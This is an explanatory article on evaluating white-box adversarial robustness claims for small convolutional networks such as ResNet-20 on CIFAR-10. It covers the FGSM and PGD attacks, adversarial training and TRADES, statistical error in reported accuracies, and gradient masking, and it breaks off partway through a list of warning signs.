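# Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 as testbeds for white-box adversarial robustness claims

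## CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and what a white-box robustness claim states

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. An image with such a change is called an adversarial example. A defence is any way of building or training a model that is meant to remove adversarial examples or make them rarer.

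Researchers first test many defences on a small convolutional network, a neural network that slides small learned filters across an image, using the 32×32-pixel photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For some defences, this is the only test. Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, its gradients and the defence. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Clean accuracy is the same share on unmodified images.

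CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, split evenly among ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), so random guessing is 10% accurate. Each image is 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most software divides by 255. ImageNet, the usual large benchmark, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks typically take in crops of 224×224 pixels, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

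### Building ResNet-20

ResNet-20 came out of a study of depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training images. This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers do nothing. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of two layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input, and the network then adds the input back:

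$$y = F(x) + x$$

If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push its weights towards zero.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" uses a deliberately simple design for CIFAR-10 because its focus is how very deep networks behave, not record accuracy. The network starts with one 3×3 convolution, followed by three stages, each with $2n$ more convolutions of the same size. The first stage has 16 channels (a channel is the output map of one filter) at the full 32×32 resolution, the second has 32 at 16×16, and the third has 64 at 8×8. The network then averages each of the 64 final maps to a single number, and a fully connected layer turns these numbers into ten class scores. This gives $6n+2$ layers with weights, or 20 when $n=3$.

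| Part of ResNet-20 | Layers | Map size | Channels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 32×32 | 16 | 464 |
| Stage 1 | 6 | 32×32 | 16 | 14,016 |
| Stage 2 | 6 | 16×16 | 32 | 51,072 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 8×8 | 64 | 203,520 |
| Classifier | 1 | – | 10 outputs | 650 |

The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes, with two parameters per channel for batch normalisation (a rescaling step after each convolution). They add up to 269,722, which matches the total in *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), a defence paper that uses ResNet-20 as its baseline. Three quarters of the parameters are in the last stage. The nine skip connections add none, because where the number of channels doubles, the shortcut fills the missing channels with zeros.

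Kaiming He and colleagues trained ResNet-20 by stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0001 and batches of 128 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. Training stopped at 64,000 steps, about 164 passes through the data. They subtracted the per-pixel mean from every image. For augmentation, they padded each side with 4 pixels, took a random 32×32 crop and flipped it horizontally at random. They used no dropout. ResNet-20 had a test error of 8.75%, or a clean accuracy of 91.25%. The 110-layer version had a test error of 6.43%.

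### ResNet-18 is the bigger network

The number in a ResNet's name counts only its layers, which causes a good deal of confusion. ResNet-18 comes from the same paper as ResNet-20, but He and colleagues designed it for ImageNet, with four stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. A convolution's weight count grows with the product of its input and output channels, so wide layers have many weights. A single 3×3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2,359,296, almost nine times as many as all of ResNet-20. The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues used has 11,173,962 parameters, about 41 times as many as ResNet-20, with two fewer layers.

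"A small ResNet" can mean either network, and results on one do not necessarily apply to the other. Even the name "ResNet-20" does not specify the number of channels. When Rakin and colleagues compare their defence with rival methods, the ResNet-20 in their table has four times the usual number of channels and 4,286,026 parameters. Many headline numbers come from still larger networks, such as WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer residual network with ten times the base number of channels.

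### The threat model and two attacks

A robustness result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) splits the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On CIFAR-10 the usual goal is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attacker has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The capability is a perturbation budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each of the image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 of the 255 levels, about 3% of the range.

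A white-box robustness claim assumes that the attacker has white-box access, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as full access to the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge with an old principle of cryptography, that one should never count on the enemy's ignorance of the method. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

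With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each colour value, how fast the model's error measure $L$ rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

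$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the weights. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible attack. It would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, and because that sum has 3,072 terms, even a tiny ε can raise the loss a lot. Networks are not linear, though, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed.

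Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, computes a fresh gradient at each, and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ denotes projection back into the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it moves any value more than ε from the original to the nearest value within ε. Values are also clipped to between 0 and 255 so that the result is still an image. PGD-7 means seven such steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget.

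Here is one step for five colour values partway through an attack, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. All numbers are on the 0–255 scale, so the budget is 8 and the step size is 2.

| Original | Budget allows | Current | Gradient sign | After the step | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 124 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 207 | + | 209 | 208 |
| 3 | −5 to 11 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 |
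| 61 | 53 to 69 | 55 | + | 57 | 57 |
| 90 | 82 to 98 | 93 | 0 | 93 | 93 |

The value that began at 200 reaches the limit of the perturbation budget. The one that began at 3 still has budget left but cannot go below 0. The value at 55 had been falling and now rises, because the gradient changed sign as the rest of the image changed. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. The value at 93 does not change because its gradient is zero. A defence that made most gradients zero or misleading would stall PGD without removing any adversarial examples.

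Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, enough to get from the original value to the edge of the budget and most of the way from one edge to the other.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

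The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, one runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8.

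This method draws on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not hold here, because the network is not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training. The method also slows training, because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network for every batch.

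Robustness also tends to cost clean accuracy, and the loss called TRADES turns that exchange into a dial. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. The robust error equals the clean error plus the boundary error, which is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer flips. They illustrate the conflict with points spread evenly along a line whose true label switches every ε. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, yet an attacker can push any point into the neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES penalises the two kinds of error separately:

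$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. In the second, $D$ measures how far the model's output on the attacked image $x'$ departs from its output on the clean one, without using the true label. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for $D$. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and write the second term's coefficient as β. The two notations are easy to confuse because a larger β puts more weight on robustness, while a larger λ puts less.

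Zhang and colleagues varied the trade-off parameter 1/λ for a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031. The network had a clean accuracy of 91.3% and a robust accuracy of 26.5% at 1/λ = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. The first tenfold increase raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while the next fivefold increase raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. Two defences can therefore differ in robust accuracy merely because they were trained with different trade-off settings, and a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

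### A complete claim, part by part

With these terms in place, a full robustness claim fits in one sentence. Rakin and colleagues supply the numbers for this one:

An adversarially trained ResNet-20 with a clean accuracy of 83.8% classifies 39.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly after an untargeted white-box PGD-7 attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The same architecture with ordinary training scored 92.1% on clean images and 0.0% under the same attack, so the defence clearly had an effect. But changing any part of the sentence makes it a different claim.

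A robustness claim has to name its dataset, because neither accuracy nor the perturbation budget ε can be compared across datasets. Mądry and colleagues' best network for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack with an ε of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% with an ε roughly a tenth as large.

The model matters too, and "the model" includes everything that runs at test time. Rakin and colleagues' own defence adds random noise to the weights of ResNet-20. With the noise on, robust accuracy was 45.9%; with the noise off, the same trained weights scored 31.5%, below the 39.1% of plain adversarial training. (Wider networks score higher as well: the version with four times the channels reached 46.1% with no noise at all.)

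Changing the norm changes the set of permitted images. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels, whereas an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures. An attack that goes outside the stated budget does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the case of a defence claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, where an adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ distance may be instructive but does not disprove the claim.

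Papers write the budget in different ways. Mądry and colleagues write 8, others write 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues write 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. That difference is small, but larger ones can affect how defences compare. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 defence models and found that the order of two defences can reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes.

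The attack and the attacker's knowledge are where a single model can yield very different numbers. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network in several ways with the same budget:

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | the network itself | 45.8% |
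| PGD-7 | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD-7 | a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Somebody who reported only the bottom row could call the network almost immune.

Evaluations also differ in the number of test images. Athalye and colleagues attacked the entire CIFAR-10 test set, and Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies on 500 images, so each image changes the result by 0.2 percentage points.

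Robust accuracy and attack success rate also have different denominators, which can mislead readers. Robust accuracy counts all test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack. The success rate of an untargeted attack, as Dong and colleagues define it, counts only images the model initially got right. The ResNet-20 above had 83.8% clean accuracy and 39.1% robust accuracy, so about 47% of the initially correct images survived the attack. The same experiment could therefore be reported as a 53% attack success rate or 39% robust accuracy.

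### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change would fool it. With a budget of 8 levels, each colour value has up to 17 settings, so a typical image has about $17^{3072}$ permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, and random trials do not help much. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

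An attack uses the gradient to search this space for a permitted image that fools the model. If it finds one, the test image is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. Search errors can therefore only raise the measured robust accuracy. The measured figure equals the true robust accuracy plus the share of test images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack failed to find it.

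Zhang and colleagues show how loose the bound can get. One TRADES network, a WideResNet-34-10 with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, scored 81.2% against the attack of Carlini and Wagner in their set-up, 61.4% against DeepFool, 56.6% against PGD-20 and 56.4% against PGD with 1,000 steps. All four are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but the 81.2% is so loose that it is nearly useless. Adding an attack can lower the bound but never raise it, so it makes sense to run several and count an image as robust only if it survives them all. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that is now a standard test, applies this idea.

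Some evidence suggests that the lowest measured accuracy is close to the true robust accuracy once more attack steps stop lowering it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. But they conceded that PGD could miss isolated points with much higher loss, and five images are a small sample.

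A certificate works from the other side. A verifier tries to prove, image by image, that no permitted change alters the model's answer. When it succeeds, no future attack within the budget can succeed on that image, however clever. When it fails, the image may still be robust and the proof technique too weak. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

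*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) bounds the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers from above with adversarial examples and from below with proofs. Comparing the two bounds also helps check the certificates, because an attack that pushed accuracy below the certified figure would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), accuracy under AutoAttack stays above certified accuracy at every budget.

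A guarantee is preferable, but proving one can take too much computation. A complete verifier, one that always reaches a verdict, can need time that grows exponentially with the number of units in the network, and the survey *SoK* (2020) considers such verifiers usable only on small models. ResNet-20 is tiny by most standards, but it has about 188,000 units that can each be on or off, so it may not be small enough. Networks can be trained so that faster proofs succeed, but this lowers their accuracy. Among the defences that Dong and colleagues tested, a network with certified training for a budget of 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 66.3%, against 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training.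 Most defence papers therefore report accuracy under attack, which is good evidence of robustness only if the attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists.

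## Why defences are compared on small models, and how finely

Most researchers with a new defence try it on a small network first, for practical reasons. Written out, the argument for doing so has four premises:

- Small networks are as easy to fool as large ones.
- Experiments on them are cheap enough to repeat.
- Everyone uses the same dataset, budget and attack, so readers can compare results across papers.
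- A method that beats another on a small network will also beat it on a large one.

A small experiment is of wider interest because its results are assumed to carry over to large networks. Only evidence from larger models can settle whether they do, however often the experiment is repeated at one size. Dong and colleagues found one ranking, of attacks rather than defences, that did not carry over even between datasets. Two methods for making adversarial images transfer between networks beat simpler attacks on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

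### Are small networks as easy to fool?

Small networks trained without a defence can lose all their accuracy under attack. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a ResNet-18 ordinary training and measured 95.28% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. MobileNet-V2, a lightweight network, fell from 91.82% to 0.00%. The undefended ResNet-20 in the previous section also scored zero, though under a different attack, PGD-7.

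Small networks are clearly vulnerable to attack, but a row of zeros cannot show how much a given defence helps different networks. After the same adversarial training, Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 48.0% and their MobileNet-V2 45.1%.

### What a training run costs

A forward pass computes class scores and a loss from an image, and a backward pass computes the gradients of that loss. Each attack step adds one pass of each kind, so adversarial training with PGD-k takes k+1 forward-backward passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training.

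That count slightly overstates the computation, because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. If a forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic, an attack step takes about two and a weight update about three. PGD-10 training then takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units per image, about 7.7 times the 3 units that ordinary training takes.

The unit depends on the network. A convolution applies each weight once at every position of its output map, so the number of multiply-adds is the number of weights times the number of positions. A 16-channel layer of ResNet-20 has 2,304 weights and 1,024 positions, which makes 2,359,296 multiply-adds. The table below totals the multiply-adds in all the convolutions and the final layer for a run of 200 passes through the 50,000 training images.

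| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Ordinary training (10¹⁵ multiply-adds) | PGD-10 training (10¹⁵ multiply-adds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 41 million | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 555 million | 17 | 128 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5,243 million | 157 | 1,206 |

ResNet-18 has 41 times the parameters of ResNet-20 but needs only 14 times the arithmetic, because most of its weights sit in layers with 4×4 maps, where each weight does little work. For the price of one WideResNet-28-10, a researcher could adversarially train 9 ResNet-18s or 129 ResNet-20s. (In hours the gap is smaller, since a tiny network cannot keep a large processor busy.)

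A big laboratory can still manage the larger runs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust models. Training a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-10 took them about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, or 48 core-hours. Testing takes time too. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) needed 11.8 hours on one GPU to run AutoAttack against a single WideResNet-28-10.

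ImageNet requires far more computation than CIFAR-10, because one pass through its training images covers roughly 1,250 times as many pixels. Croce and colleagues found that attacking all 50,000 of its validation images took too much computation, so they used a fixed subset of 5,000. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also tests on 5,000 for the same reason.

Small experiments need so little compute that researchers can repeat them, but they often don't. Li and colleagues give one figure per method and no spread between runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness and found that none reported a confidence interval.

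### Shared settings, different networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard designed to make results comparable. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues fix the budget at 8/255, attack every model with AutoAttack and run the evaluation themselves. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices at test time or run an optimisation loop to reach an answer, because standard attacks are unreliable against these. When they described the leaderboard, it had 63 entries for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. A new defence could therefore be compared with about ten times as many existing defences on CIFAR-10, which is a good reason to use it, and each new CIFAR-10 entry adds to the comparisons available.

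Networks tested with the same attack can still differ in size and training data. The top three entries at the time were WideResNets with 70 or 106 layers, and two of them had trained on additional images from outside CIFAR-10. The 70-layer version has 267 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as ResNet-20. Leaderboard position therefore depends on network size and the amount of data as well as the method, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold size and data fixed.

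Testing at a single budget can also miss changes in how defences rank. For example, Dong and colleagues found that a TRADES network was ahead of an ordinary adversarially trained one at ε = 0.05 but behind at ε = 0.15. Both budgets are above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), so the leaderboard would show only the TRADES lead.

### A broken defence and a surviving one

If an attacker breaks a defence on ResNet-20, then the general claim that it makes convolutional networks robust is false, but a defence that survives there hasn't been shown to work on any other network. The best argument for small testbeds is therefore that they can rule out bad ideas with little compute.

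After a defence is broken on a small network, one can still claim that it works on networks above a certain size. Whether that claim is plausible depends on why the defence failed. Some defences put a step in front of the network that blocks the attacker's gradients, and an attacker gets past it by substituting an approximation. The step would have the same weakness in front of a larger network, so there is little reason to expect the defence to work there.

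A defence that needs capacity may fail on a small network. Adversarial training, for example, requires a network to fit every training image along with slightly perturbed versions of it. Li and colleagues give small networks' limited capacity as a reason for training them to imitate larger robust ones. Robust accuracy on the training images can help identify this problem. If it is low there as well as on the test images, the network has not fitted the perturbed training images, and a larger network might.

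The same generated training images could help a large network and hurt a small one. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class, drew very blurry images from it and mixed them into the adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when 80% of the images in each batch were real, but fell when less than half were, as their theory predicts for a network of limited capacity. Such a network has to use its capacity on whatever images it gets, so the generated ones should follow the same distribution as the real ones. With unlimited capacity, the generator only has to cover the real images and avoid images that would fool the classifier that labels them. A failure on ResNet-20 would therefore show that generated images don't always help, but not whether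 they help large networks.

How defences compare can also depend on the training data, even with the architecture fixed. In their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with TRADES and with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies. Using only CIFAR-10 images, MART and TRADES reached 51.93% and 51.91% robust accuracy, both about 1.1 points above plain adversarial training. With additional images, TRADES was still 1.0 point ahead of plain adversarial training, but MART was 0.2 points behind it.

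### The error from having only 10,000 images

Robust accuracy is a proportion measured on a sample of images. If the test images are a random sample of those someone might have collected, the 95% interval around a measured proportion $p$ on $n$ images is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Many robust accuracies are near 50%, where the 95% confidence interval is widest. At 50%, the interval is ±1.0 percentage point on 10,000 images, ±1.4 on 5,000 and ±3.1 on 1,000. For a clean accuracy of 95%, it is ±0.4 points on 10,000 images.

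Li and colleagues report gains of a typical size for this literature. Their ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 52.46% under AutoAttack, against 52.02% for the best of eight rival methods, a lead of 0.44 points, or 44 images out of 10,000. If each method had been tested on its own random set of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would be ±1.4 points, and the lead would be weak evidence that their method is better.

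But the methods faced the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Some images are easy for both networks and some are hopeless for both, and neither kind affects the difference. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. If the new method alone is right on $b$ images and the old one alone on $c$, the difference and its interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

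McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this situation, uses the same two counts. Here is what they would imply for a lead of 44 images under three made-up levels of disagreement:

| Images on which the networks disagree | Only the new method right | Only the old method right | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 172 | 128 | 0.44 ± 0.34 |
| 600 | 322 | 278 | 0.44 ± 0.48 |
| 1,500 | 772 | 728 | 0.44 ± 0.76 |

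The lead is distinguishable from zero if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 500 images. Li and colleagues published only the totals, so readers cannot tell which row is closest. A file with one line per test image would show this and take almost no effort to publish.

### What the training seed adds

A paired test compares two trained networks, but a paper about a defence makes a claim about two training methods. Each method would have produced a somewhat different network with another random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images.

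In ordinary training, the choice of seed alone can change clean accuracy by half a percentage point, even between seeds that aren't unusual. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found accuracies around 90.5% as common as accuracies around 91.0%.

Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times in 2020. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23%, and clean accuracy varied much more, at 84.85 ± 1.20%. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39% for ten runs of the same architecture with a better recipe. Results can vary more with single-step adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports spreads of 0.12 to 0.89 points over three seeds among the methods that did not collapse. The attack adds almost nothing to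 this variation. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, the results varied by less than 0.02 points.

If we treat these spreads as standard deviations, we can calculate how many runs are needed to detect a half-point gain. The table gives the 95% interval for the difference between two methods.

| Runs per method | Spread of 0.23 points per run | Spread of 0.39 points per run |
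|---|---|---|
| 1 (spread known from elsewhere) | ±0.64 | ±1.08 |
| 3 | ±0.52 | ±0.88 |
| 5 | ±0.34 | ±0.57 |
| 10 | ±0.22 | ±0.37 |

With one run each, a gain of half a point is within the noise in both columns. Five runs each are enough at the lower spread, and between five and ten are needed at the higher. On ResNet-20, ten runs for each of two methods would use less than a sixth of the arithmetic of one WideResNet-28-10 run. The spread for ResNet-20 may differ from that for a WideResNet, but measuring it takes little compute.

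Given these numbers, neither of Li and colleagues' gains on CIFAR-10, 0.44 points for ResNet-18 and 0.58 for MobileNet-V2, would be convincing on its own. They also found gains of 0.49 and 0.72 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All four gains are over the best of eight rivals, and together they are better evidence than any one of them, so some real improvement is plausible. Its size is much less certain. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.32 and 0.92 points lower than that of those best rivals, so part of the gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Li and colleagues also reproduced all the rival results themselves, which is normal practice, but reproductions vary too. Gowal and colleagues' version of one published WideResNet-34-20 scored 52.91% where the original scored 53.38%, a gap of about half a point that they described as "in line".

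Le and Cao report a far larger seed effect, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified accuracy across ten small MNIST networks whose clean accuracy was nearly identical. This is not good evidence about adversarial training, because the networks were trained ordinarily, the test used only 100 images, and the figure comes from a perturbation budget at which certified accuracy was falling steeply (the mean dropped from 82% to 22% as ε went from 0.006 to 0.008).

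### Choosing on the test set

Seed variation distorts comparisons more when researchers pick the best run by its test score. The best of ten runs that differ only in their seed scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the spreads above, a method that does nothing would appear to improve the score by 0.35 or 0.60 points.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether lucky seeds keep their advantage on other images. His ordinary CIFAR-10 training averaged 94.42% clean accuracy, but some seeds exceeded 95%, with over a tenth fewer errors than average. He split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and found that, with long training, seeds that did well on one half hardly did better on the other. The lucky networks had got more of those particular images right by chance and were not noticeably better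 classifiers. Robust accuracy, which Jordan did not measure, might behave differently, but the remedy is still to select networks using images that play no part in the final score. Gowal and colleagues did this in 2020, choosing both the stopping point and the better of two runs by robust accuracy on 1,024 separate validation images.

The whole field also reuses the same test set. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and warned that some attacks may already be overfitted to the few models researchers usually attack. On one popular CIFAR-10 model, the best attack led the next by 0.03 percentage points, or three images.

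Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured how reusing the test set affects clean accuracy in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They collected about 2,000 new images by a procedure close to the original one, and most models lost between 4 and 10 points on them. Models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too, which suggests that the new images were harder and that years of tuning had not distorted the ranking. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on these new images. Both results concern models that differ by many points, so they provide little evidence about whether a lead of half a point would persist on new images.

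### Duplicates and wrong labels

*Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A network can classify these correctly by memorising the training image. Every method is tested on the same 330 or so images, so most of the effect cancels in a comparison, but a method that memorises more benefits more. Suppose one method classifies 90% of attacked training images correctly and another 75%, and that near-duplicates behave like training images. The first method then gets about 50 more of these test images right than the second, which is half a percentage point of accuracy on the full test set.

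Wrong labels are rarer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, had people check them, and confirmed errors in 54 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images (0.54%). A network is marked wrong for recognising the object in such an image and right for repeating the labelling error. Every method is tested on the same 54 images, so they should rarely decide a comparison, although they outnumber Li and colleagues' 44-image lead on ResNet-18.

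## When a measured robust accuracy can be trusted

How much a measured robust accuracy overstates the true one depends on the defence. For plain adversarial training and its close relatives, the error with a decent PGD attack seems to be only a few points. For instance, the TRADES network that kept 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20 has 53.08% under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with some other defences had a reported robust accuracy around 50% but turned out to have almost none. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial images that still exist.

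### Three ways to mask a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted masked gradients into three kinds in 2018. One kind, shattered gradients, comes from a component with no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network, a tiny change to a value usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yet a change of 8 levels often changes the rounded value.

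Gradients are random when a defence draws random numbers at test time. The attacker computes a gradient using one draw, and the network then classifies the adversarial image using another.

Vanishing gradients are correct in principle but too small for the computer to represent. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually maximises. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient for an image of class $y$ is

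$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image scores of 6, 4 and 1. The first class then has a probability of 88%, and the gradient is large enough for PGD to use. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change its prediction on any image, so it is exactly as robust as before. But the second class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term in the gradient formula becomes zero, and PGD cannot move.

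Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little against it. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to measure its robust accuracy much more accurately.

### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working. Athalye and colleagues listed five that point to masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
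- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
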